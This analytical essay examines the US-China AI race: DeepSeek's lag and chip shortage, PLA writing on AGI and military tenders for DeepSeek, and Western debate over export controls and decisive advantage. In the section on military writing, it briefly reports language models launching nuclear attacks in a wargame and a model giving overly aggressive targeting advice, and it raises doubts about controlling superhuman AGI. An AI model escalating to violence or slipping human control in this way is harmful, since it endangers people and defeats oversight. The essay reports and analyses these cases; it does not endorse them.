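His defense of openness had also become more specific. He planned to keep publishing DeepSeek's models, probably including the strongest, and said this didn't hurt sales because other companies struggled to run them as cheaply as DeepSeek could. He considered a sixfold margin safe under those conditions, but not a hundredfold one. Open publication therefore does little harm to DeepSeek's sales, partly because the weights alone don't give others all of its skill. That is reassuring for its investors, but a country that hopes to catch up by downloading models would still lack some of that skill.

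Not everyone in Chinese AI expects companies to stay open once they no longer need to. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, told a Beijing panel in March 2024 that the best company would never publish its models, while the third or fourth might do so to gain ground. Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, translated the discussion. If Li is right, Chinese companies publish their models because they are behind, and would stop if China took the lead. Liang insists that DeepSeek is different, and so far it has behaved as he promised.

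### AGI with no critical point

Liang also laid out a route to AGI for the investors. Models had learned to reason step by step and were now learning to act as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. They still lacked continual learning. After two months getting to know a company, a new employee can work from a brief instruction, but a model needs all the background spelled out every time. Liang admitted that nobody had found a method that worked, though DeepSeek had several promising ideas. Once models could learn continually, he said, they would be able to do whatever people do, including develop their own successors. Robots would come last, and AI would do much of the work of building them.

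An investor asked whether this meant that AGI would arrive without a critical point. "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear," Liang replied. AI could speed up AI research, so progress might accelerate later. He said people called this stage a singularity out of habit, but it was a continuous process and perhaps a long one. DeepSeek had already begun to act on the idea. Its next model was meant first to help its own staff build the model after that.

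The first half of his answer counts against a decisive advantage. If there is no threshold, the leader doesn't win on any single day, and a follower can keep gaining. The second half counts in favor of one, because on a steepening curve the same lag in months means a growing gap in capability. The outcome depends on how steep the curve becomes and how long the steep part lasts, and his only hint was "perhaps long". His two main beliefs are also in tension, because if AI is going to do AI research, it will need chips, which he says China lacks.

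Liang never said whether the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others, and as far as the transcript shows, he didn't discuss military power. He said that DeepSeek would certainly build AGI if its team stayed together, and that other setbacks would delay it by perhaps a year. His calm about a year's delay suggests that he doesn't expect the winner to shut everyone else out, but he may not have thought about it much, or may not have wanted to raise it with his investors.

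ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, and that a follower naturally hopes the race is far from over. That seems fair, since Liang's confidence that there is plenty of time is also what makes his company worth investing in.

### The view from the other laboratories

In January 2026, leading researchers from Chinese companies spoke at AGI-Next, a summit at Tsinghua University in Beijing. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20 percent. One suggested that even this might be "highly optimistic".

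Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute. Liang's later figure of a twentieth falls within that range. Lin was most concerned about how each side used its compute. He said OpenAI and others were putting enormous resources into the next generation of research, while Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". Popularity can make a shortage worse, because chips used to serve users are unavailable for experiments. This is a problem for the theory that wide use will put China in the lead, at least until it can get more chips.

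Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, warned that excitement about Chinese open models gave a misleading picture, and that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies had many unreleased models. If so, comparing only released models would understate the American lead. Tang offered no evidence of how good the unreleased models were. But the chief scientist of a company that sells open models has little reason to belittle them, and Liang reportedly said something similar in May. He thought DeepSeek could roughly match the models then available at its current model size, but would need a much larger model to match one rival's large unreleased model, which he thought was well ahead.

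Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could well be Chinese, since Chinese companies had come from behind to lead in electric cars and other manufacturing. But he thought China's AI companies would need better chips, more business customers and a greater willingness to take risks. He said they were expert at getting the most out of a few chips, but not yet at defining the next way of doing things. Liang had made the same complaint in 2024.

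The odds given at the summit are for a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders, and those odds can be low even if the lag is very short. A company could trail by three months for five years without ever overtaking anyone. If the estimate of somewhat under one in five is about right, American companies can expect to stay ahead for several years but can't count on it.

Insiders' views on what holds China back have also changed. On the 2024 panel, Li Hang called the shortage of compute a relatively short-term problem and said that training talented people was most critical in the long run. Two years later, Liang said talent was plentiful and compute was scarce. Part of the explanation may be that Chinese companies had by then trained enough people but had not been able to secure enough chips.

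Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing and is dean of the school of public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, warned early against overconfidence. In February 2025, while *People's Daily* was celebrating DeepSeek, he wrote that its success deserved praise but did not change America's overall lead. The Korea Times' *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over* quotes his warning that "excessive nationalism would be detrimental for China" as competition grew fiercer.

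Zheng said that even after DeepSeek, China still couldn't make the most advanced chips and had worse data than America. American companies drew on data from the whole world, while China's was cut off by a restricted internet and scattered among companies, ministries and regions that didn't share it. He used this to argue for looser regulation and a national policy of open models, so he had a reason to stress the problem. But Liang also reported a different data problem. High-quality examples that experts write or label for training are as expensive in China as in America, and Chinese companies had begun serious work on them only about six months before the meeting. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data. Liang thought the industry could largely fix this within a year, and that more money wouldn't speed it up much.

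### What DeepSeek has published about its own lag

DeepSeek's technical reports are a more reliable record of what the company is willing to say than a leaked transcript. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, released in December 2025, says that "the performance gap between closed-source and open-source models appears to be widening", with closed models improving much faster and becoming increasingly better at complex tasks. It gives three reasons: open models used an inefficient design for long texts, their developers spent too little compute on the later stages of training, and the models were worse at following instructions and acting as agents in unfamiliar situations.

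It is striking that DeepSeek wrote this less than a year after R1, but the passage comes from the opening of a paper, where researchers usually describe a problem before announcing that they have solved it. Two paragraphs later, DeepSeek wrote that V3.2 was "significantly narrowing the performance gap" and that an experimental version had matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in reasoning. DeepSeek was also comparing open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, although by then the leading open models were mostly Chinese.

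DeepSeek's V4 report says the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, which suggested that it "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The estimate applies only to reasoning, where answers are easy to check and DeepSeek has always been strong. V4 Pro still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge. It was slightly worse than the best closed models on public tests of agents, and in DeepSeek's own trials it beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5.

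Within a few weeks in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek published an estimate that it lagged by three to six months, and Liang apparently told investors it was somewhere between six months and two years. The estimates differ partly because the report compares V4 with released models on one kind of task, while Liang was talking about American AI in general and had at least one unreleased model in mind. Independent measurements, covered in a later section, are a better guide than either.

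### Who gains from which estimate

The two estimates also differ roughly as one would expect from their audiences. Developers choosing a model read the V4 report, and for them a small gap at a low price is attractive. Investors want to know what their money will buy, and a founder who is one or two years behind for lack of chips can promise to spend it on chips. Liang made that promise and said he would be delighted to have spent all the money within six months. Doing the job with a twentieth of the compute is both a boast and an admission. Liang himself called it a "narrative" and said he wanted to rewrite it.

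Liang was at least betting his own money on it. According to Sinocism, he put 20 billion yuan into the round, twice as much as Tencent, the next largest investor. The host of the meeting asked the others not to pass on sensitive figures such as the number of chips, so Liang probably wasn't trying to influence Washington. He may have had Beijing in mind, since a state AI fund was among the investors.

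The speakers at AGI-Next knew that officials would hear them. The United States had recently approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and eWeek mentions reports that Beijing had urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips. An engineer who wanted H200s had good reason to say in public that compute was the bottleneck. American supporters of export controls could cite the same remarks as proof that the controls work. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) cites the leak as evidence of how much the shortage matters.

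Nearly all of these people would benefit from having more chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to gain. Still, the members of the 2024 panel had much the same interest and ranked talent first. The insiders also contradicted the official line that blockades only make China stronger, which doesn't seem likely to win favor in Beijing. They are believable when they say that compute holds them back, but they could much more easily adjust their estimates of how far, in months or in odds, to suit the listener.

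## Chinese military writing on AGI and the army's use of DeepSeek

On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese military's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, printed a full-page essay by two Chinese officers, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, called "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考). Rong and Hu fear an enemy's AGI, which they would have little reason to do if they were sure that nobody could dominate others by reaching AGI first. They don't mention DeepSeek and must have finished writing before anyone could react to R1, so the essay shows how they thought about AGI before cheap Chinese models became an argument against monopoly.

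Both men belong to the College of Joint Operations at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains the military's most senior commanders. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, and Xi Jinping signed the order for one of his military awards. The newspaper's readers are mainly serving personnel, and its editors check that articles fit the positions of the party and the military. The essay is therefore good evidence of what a respected officer is allowed to tell the troops about AGI. But it is a signed piece on page seven, not doctrine, and much of it consists of unanswered questions.

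The article appeared in a long-running column on "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for war in which AI helps forces decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA expects this stage to follow mechanization and the spread of computer networks. There is little of the usual doubt here about whether the Chinese term means AGI. Rong and Hu spell out 通用人工智能 once and then write "AGI" in Latin letters, and the editor's introduction describes it as intelligence on a par with humans'.

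### How AGI would change war

Rong and Hu believe AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They write that many people think large models can do only that, and remember that cyberwarfare also fell short of early hopes. Rong and Hu expect AGI to react faster and know more than any person, and to make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. More important, in their view, it would speed up science and technology as a whole.

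That last claim is close to the Western case for a decisive advantage. A country whose AGI accelerated its research could improve many weapons at once, and a rival that copied one of them would still be behind on the others. Rong and Hu don't take the argument this far, and they don't estimate how much AGI would speed up research or how long a follower would need to catch up.

Their remarks on proliferation support the argument that no country can monopolize a lead. Unlike nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, they write, AGI has a low threshold for use and spreads easily. They expect the cheap equipment it makes possible to set off a new arms race, much as recent wars led small and medium-sized countries to buy drones in large numbers. But they also expect technological gaps between countries to lead some of them to use immature AGI weapons in battle.

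They then consider whether AGI might end war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, so better estimates from AGI might prevent some of them. Rong and Hu are doubtful, because AGI could also make leaders overconfident. And if it favors the attacker, the best defense is to strike first. Each side then has to worry that the other will do so, and even defensive preparations look threatening.

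This pressure makes a lead more dangerous but not useless. A follower might attack the leader while it still could, and the leader would then never enjoy its advantage in peace. But a follower would be unlikely to take that risk unless it thought the lead was about to become decisive.

Rong and Hu are more skeptical about AGI as an "ultimate deterrent", a weapon so powerful that nobody can use it. Armies have no experience of AGI, so they could easily overestimate an enemy's. An AGI's owner would also have to decide whether to let it fire by itself. Requiring human approval would make the threat much weaker, but removing that requirement would leave life and death to a machine. Rong and Hu cite an experiment in which language models playing a wargame launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. They also ask whether anyone could control an AGI that had surpassed human ability.

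For these reasons, a country might fail to turn even a lasting lead into power over others. Most of the civilian case against monopoly lacks this kind of argument. But the argument applies mainly to threats. A country that used AGI to find its enemy's submarines or disable its command networks would not need to deter the enemy.

Rong and Hu also write that when two sides differ greatly in ability, the weaker one may get no chance to act at all. They wonder whether simulations could settle a war before it began, and whether small nations would stand a chance once AGI had made it easy to manipulate what people believe. They end by warning that the first things to attend to are how to cooperate with AGI and how to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

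A surprise attack can do great damage without bringing lasting dominance, as Japan found after Pearl Harbor, so Rong and Hu could give this warning without believing in decisive advantage. The warning is still hard to reconcile with the idea that coming second would be safe. They accept that AGI will spread, but they don't conclude that the first country to have it would gain little.

### Military lessons from DeepSeek

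Chinese defense writers who discussed DeepSeek after R1 were mostly interested in cost and self-reliance. *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* (2025), an article in the American publication *Defense One*, quotes one of them, Xu Bingjun, a researcher at the Huayu think tank in Beijing and the state-affiliated Liaowang Institute. Xu called DeepSeek a "paradigm shift in military AI" and argued that its low computing cost would let the defense sector train advanced systems on consumer-grade hardware. That may be true of small, specialized models, but DeepSeek used H800s, which are data center chips.

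In May 2025 Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, called the air battle between India and Pakistan another "DeepSeek moment", meaning that Chinese technology had again surprised the world. Pakistani pilots in Chinese J-10 fighters had shot down French-made Rafales, though he added that the J-10 would not always win. The comparison is about national confidence and arms exports, and has no bearing on whether a lead in AI can last.

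Researchers inside the PLA have been more technical. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study by Cheung and Lau (2025) for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found that these researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on less powerful Huawei processors. The attraction is that foreign suppliers can't cut the military off. This is Wang Yi's argument about blockades applied to the armed forces. Qi Dapeng's prediction of a multipolar order goes further than these writings.

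Some of the praise is doubtful. One paper from the National University of Defense Technology claims that DeepSeek's design uses about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems, and another study claims that DeepSeek is an eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check either claim.

Other military researchers, at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, thought R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and warned that V3 sometimes gave risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They also described V3 as the more compact model, but the full versions are the same size, so they may have been using reduced versions.

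### Tenders, patents and fielded systems

In *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged it "very likely" that the PLA had adopted DeepSeek's models by early 2025, and likely that it was using them for intelligence work. The second judgment relies on a contractor's claim that it supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analyzing public information. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

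Before DeepSeek, PLA researchers had used American open-weight models. Haver recounts that in June 2024 a group including researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences described an intelligence model it had built on Meta's Llama. Although Meta had chosen to publish Llama's weights, this is strong evidence for the claim that published weights spread an advance to everyone, because they reached a rival's military within a year or so.

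Tenders are the largest source of information about the PLA's use of DeepSeek. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters investigation published in October 2025, drew on a review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records (Baptista and Potkin, 2025). The reporters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek, and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau counted dozens of such DeepSeek tenders over six months. The procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of what the PLA buys. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, perhaps because they adapt faster than state-owned ones.

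The tenders cover tasks ranging from office work to attack. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, CSET, April 2026) describes one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that would translate, draft documents and analyze flight paths. Others were for using DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a network on which personnel practice hacking and defense.

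The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published more recent examples in a joint report in November 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA sought servers in January 2026 for a command system that would support both DeepSeek and Qwen. In May it asked for comments on a project in which DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models would all have to work offline. A July notice concerned medical records. The report also describes a notice for a cyber range with the same requirements as the one from Anhui, so the two may belong to one project.

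Open weights suit a military because it can use them on an isolated network without telling the developer, as the May project shows. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, but the tenders alone can't confirm this, since anyone can download the models.

Baptista and Potkin found a patent filing from Beihang University that uses DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions about small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed does not show whether the assessments were any good.

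There is much less evidence of systems in use. In February 2025, weeks after R1 came out, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat support by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. The unveiling does not show that the P60 is in service. Cheung and Lau report that a leading designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. In October 2025, Cheung and Lau described adoption as still "nascent." A year later, the House committees had not identified a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

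### What the purchases suggest

The PLA's public purchases look more like a search for many small improvements than a race to AGI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. Most had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Many were meant to offset particular American strengths, for example by helping to detect ships and submarines or counter satellites. Others were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA hopes will compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

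The same researchers wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs", according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. One would expect this from generals who think wide use matters more than being first, but also from generals who think AGI could be decisive and leave it to DeepSeek and other companies, which build China's best models anyway.

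*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes PLA drills in "counter-AI warfare", in which troops change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, or feed false data to an enemy's systems. The PLA evidently believes it can reduce an opponent's advantage in AI without having equally good AI itself. This is a reason to doubt that the side with better AI always wins, at least with current target-recognition systems. An AGI that could notice the deception and adapt would be harder to counter.

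American hardware still matters to Chinese military researchers, even with cheap models available. Baptista and Potkin found 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend among those from the previous two years by the National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with defense ties. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research center at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions affected its AI research "to some degree".

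McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen banned H100s in May 2025, for research using models it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Sixteen would be far too few to train a frontier model. DeepSeek-70B was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's outputs. If so, both the chips the laboratory requested and the model DeepSeek had adapted were American. McFaul and Bresnick use such requests to argue for tighter export controls, but acknowledge that the documents don't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

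Military researchers also use closed American models to train their own. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents on distillation. In one 2025 paper, members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize military source code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries, so that later work could stay inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was well behind the best models by then. Some of the other papers only describe shrinking a model to fit on a drone, which doesn't require an American model. But *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), the Jamestown study behind part of the review, identifies step-by-step reasoning, where American laboratories lead most clearly, as the main capability to gain.

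All of this comes from what the PLA and its researchers have let outsiders see. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, and the PLA had published the requests they studied largely to attract companies that hadn't worked for it before. A secret AGI program would not have appeared in those requests. *PLA Watch #1* (Asia Society, 2025) reports that Beijing has curtailed official sources and tightened its control over military content online. Rong and Hu's essay has had no obvious successor in the military press, possibly because the PLA has lost interest in the subject or now discusses it in private.

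## The Western case that scale keeps the lead, and Western dissent

Western defenders of export controls think cheap training makes compute more valuable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued this shortly after R1's release, and Lennart Heim, who led compute research at RAND, did so in several commentaries in 2025. Anthropic extended the argument to 2028 in a May 2026 policy paper. They all say that the country with far more chips can stay ahead, but they differ on how much that lead would be worth. As they would expect, Chinese military researchers kept asking for Nvidia chips after DeepSeek gave its models away.

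### DeepSeek on the cost curve

Amodei began *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* with two trends. The first is that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training. As a hypothetical example, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. The second is that better methods and chips keep lowering the cost of training a model of a given quality. Amodei guessed that this cost was falling by a factor of about four each year.

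By that standard, Amodei concluded, V3 was on trend at best. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet most of a year before DeepSeek trained V3, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. Amodei thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, by about as much as if DeepSeek had halved its training budget, which meant the trend implied a cost of roughly an eighth of Sonnet's. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that is a little under $4 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. Amodei did see something new in a Chinese company being the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

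The calculation depends on Amodei's guess about the trend, but Heim and his co-authors reached similar figures. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Heim wrote that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, while hardware performance per dollar doubled every two years. Together, those trends also cut costs fourfold a year. In *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, published by Just Security, Konstantin Pilz and Heim calculated that the final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by early 2025. Even if costs had only halved over the year, V3 would have been expected to cost about $7.5 million, modestly more than DeepSeek spent. Amodei is therefore probably right that V3 didn't overturn the economics of AI.

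But a follower can match the leader's current model without cutting costs faster than the trend. If training costs fall fourfold a year and budgets stay the same, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget can train an equally good model about 20 months later. The cost curve explains DeepSeek's success, but that success is still a problem for a country that wants to keep a capability to itself.

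### Experiments, users and AI workers

Amodei and Heim reply that the leader benefits from the same savings. A more efficient method that lets a company with few chips reproduce an existing model also lets a company with many chips train a better one. Amodei expected American companies to put all their savings into smarter models and to spend more each year, because smarter models are so valuable.

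He thought R1 was a special case because training models to reason step by step was new. At that stage, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to do it well. He predicted this would "rapidly cease to be true" once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. So far the prediction has not held up well. More than a year later, DeepSeek estimated V4's lag in reasoning at only three to six months.

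Results of this kind do less to weaken Heim's argument, because it concerns everything companies do with compute besides the final training run. Lin and Heim compare developers to chemists who try many mixtures before finding the right formula. Developers' failed attempts also use chips. Heim and Huang write that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute to serve users. The same chips can generate examples for training the next model, so a company that is short of chips falls behind in research as well as in sales.

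In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim predicted that China would probably match American models that year, and said this would matter less than people feared. He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but not many products for many customers. If AI systems come to work like remote employees, a country with ten times the compute can run roughly ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics and AI research itself. Heim may have overestimated Chinese models, since DeepSeek itself described a widening gap that December.

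Like Di Dongsheng and Huang Ping, Heim believes wide use of AI may matter more than having the best model, but he draws the opposite conclusion because wide use takes chips and the United States has more of them. Lin Junyang's complaint that daily demand was stretching Chinese companies to the limit supports him. But ten times the compute doesn't guarantee ten times the useful work. Chinese companies may get more out of each chip by running smaller models, and a factory has a limited number of jobs for AI to do, however many copies its owner can afford.

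### Controls that take time

Heim and Huang argue that, despite the importance of compute, the chip controls had not yet held DeepSeek back because the real restrictions began only with the H800 ban of October 2023, and Chinese companies were still using data centers they had equipped earlier. They expected the companies to feel the controls when they needed to replace or expand those data centers.

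Amodei wrote that he didn't believe anyone had designed the export controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He said they were meant to keep out the millions he thought it would take to build AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but could hardly hide a hundred billion. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also describes a delay before the controls limit China. China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, but would need millions for a single frontier model by 2030 if the trend continued.

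This is a reasonable account of how controls work, but supporters can also use it to excuse any failure by saying that the effect is still to come. Amodei at least gave dates. His account of DeepSeek's chip supply is more doubtful. He cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that it had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H100 and H800, and argued that it was not much shorter of resources than American companies. According to the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting, it had the equivalent of only about 20,000 in May 2026, most of them new. If so, DeepSeek probably built V3 and R1 with far fewer chips than Amodei supposed. Its efficiency would then be more impressive, and the controls would have been hurting it more than he thought.

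Lin and Heim also reject the claim that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. If less compute led to better innovation, they write, small startups would lead the field, and they don't. This shows that scarcity is a handicap overall, but it could still lead engineers to particular savings. John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls may be speeding up China's progress in this way.

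### From a short lead to a long one

By 2026 the defenders of controls had to explain why a large advantage in chips had produced only a small lead in models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the American lead at "at least several months". It said Chinese companies had stayed that close through talent, by obtaining banned chips through smugglers or renting them in data centers abroad, and by distilling American models on a large scale. If Washington stopped both the chip access and the distillation, Anthropic wrote, it might be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then not match a model released in America in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

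Anthropic expects such a lead to grow. More compute allows more experiments, which yield better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Each step speeds up as AI models do more of the research themselves, so the lead may widen just when AI becomes most powerful. This is the strongest part of the Western case, because a follower with less compute can learn every published method and still be unable to run as many AI researchers. But the argument holds only if the extra research keeps producing large improvements and the leader can stop them from spreading.

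Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that copying explains as much as Anthropic says. He told a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only so much and that Chinese researchers had published genuine innovations (Chan, 2026). If he is right, stopping distillation would lengthen China's lag by less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic also wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from openness, but two months later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.

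### How much the lead would be worth

None of these defenders says that the first country to build AGI would certainly dominate the rest, though Amodei comes closest. In his January 2025 essay he described a "unipolar" world in which only the United States and its allies have millions of chips and the powerful AI that comes with them. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but that because AI can help build smarter AI, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He didn't think equality would be stable either, because if both countries had such AI, China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. On this view, the case for controls doesn't depend on an American lead being decisive, because a tie would also be dangerous for the United States.

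Anthropic's 2028 paper describes a continuing contest with no finish line, but still claims that a lead would matter greatly. In its favorable scenario, America's overwhelming advantage deters aggression, attracts allies and gives Washington leverage over Beijing, and the larger alliance then strengthens the lead. That would be lasting predominance, but not the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition. Anthropic also says that a government can field a new military capability in "weeks, not years".

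Heim claims only an advantage, and he and Huang accept that AI capabilities will inevitably spread and that models may not protect their owner's position for long. They say controls "buy valuable time", and that a shortage of compute would hamper mass surveillance much more than uses that need only one copy of a model. Heim wants the United States to use its chips to transform its economy, which would take years and has little to do with reaching AGI a few months early.

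### Western writers who expect no monopoly

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, concluded in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that superhuman AI "won't be monopolized". At OpenAI he had seen other companies match each advance, typically within months, and usually for much less money because they could build on published research. He argued that advanced AI takes money, chips and talented people, and that the United States has no secret ingredient to protect. He thought China was so far along in chipmaking that nothing short of a ruinous war could stop it.

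But Brundage leaves open that a lead could be long or harmful. He allows that the United States might build "dramatically better" models than China if automated engineers set off an intelligence explosion. He argues that even second place would give China great military and economic power. The United States could still hold a large lead, just as it would win an air war against most of the many countries that have fighter aircraft.

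Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, is more skeptical about dominance, describing himself in his *2025 letter* as a skeptic of decisive strategic advantage (DSA) but not of AI. He thinks China is behind, but not by years, so Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if an American one built superintelligence. "Unless the DSA is decisive immediately," he writes, America might lose its monopoly as it lost the one on the atomic bomb. In a fast takeoff, however, the advantage might be decisive immediately. Wang also expects China's abundant electricity to help once chips are no longer the main constraint.

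Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* and compares AI with the atomic bomb. He argues that being first to the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany had built it, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. He concludes that the importance of being first in AI depends on whether AI will be a greater weapon than the bomb, and whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long rivalry. He leaves both questions open.

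In an essay for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin argues that competitors will replicate AGI, and that a rival could catch up before the leading country had put its lead to military use. Certifying a model for secret American military work can take over a year, and he cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. He makes an exception for a country ready to launch an untested AI in an all-out surprise attack. His example is good evidence of peacetime habits, but a government that believed it had a decisive weapon might drop its usual procedures.

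Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, thinks the delay would be far longer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he writes that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He notes that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic now expects it by 2028. He also disputes that China would be better at putting AI to use, since its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

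A reader replied that Ding had barely considered recursive self-improvement. Ding does mention it, but his evidence that it will be slow is an OpenAI experiment. Three engineers had AI write all the code for a product, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its output. The experiment is a poor guide to how much supervision a more capable AI would need. Ding's history of electricity is much stronger evidence if people still have to do most of the adapting.

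Chan says China is running several AI races at once, in efficiency, adoption, and the use of AI in robots and factories, while also trying to become self-sufficient in chips. He agrees that American models are ahead by several months or more, but expects the eventual winner to be the country that gets the broadest economic and social gains from AI. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, holds a similar view. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre wrote that there are at least five races, including the integration of AI into the economy and into national security organizations, and that reaching the frontier first is not enough. Kahl later went further in the Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race*. According to its subtitle, neither country can achieve true dominance.

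### Different advice, and who profits from it

These writers accept part of the Chinese conclusion, but few of them support Beijing's demand that Washington lift its restrictions. Brundage wants tighter chip controls, along with cooperation on measuring dangerous capabilities, keeping AI under human control and setting rules for military AI. Chan would keep the controls but considers them a partial solution that slows China for now and pushes it to build its own chip industry. He wants Washington to put most of its effort into electricity supply, American open models and compute for university researchers. Dan Wang also recommends strengthening the United States, through more power stations, more manufacturing and wider use of AI.

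Graylin's position is closest to Beijing's. He would limit the controls to military threats and to cyber, biological, nuclear and similar dangers, and he calls the attempt to deny China any frontier capability unenforceable. But even he accepts that some controls could buy time in a war. Ding objects that the drawbacks of controls depend on how soon AI affects national power. If that takes a decade or more, China has time to build the chip industry that the controls encourage, and the United States gains little from delaying China now.

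Several participants have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that charge much less, and it has asked Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts exports. Semafor noted in March 2025 that Anthropic's support for stronger controls set it apart from Nvidia and Microsoft. Graylin says the loudest believers in decisive advantage are AI laboratories and investors who want public money and light regulation, but he spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. Ding says many people qualified to criticize Anthropic's paper, including former officials who shaped Biden's AI policy, now work there or hope to.

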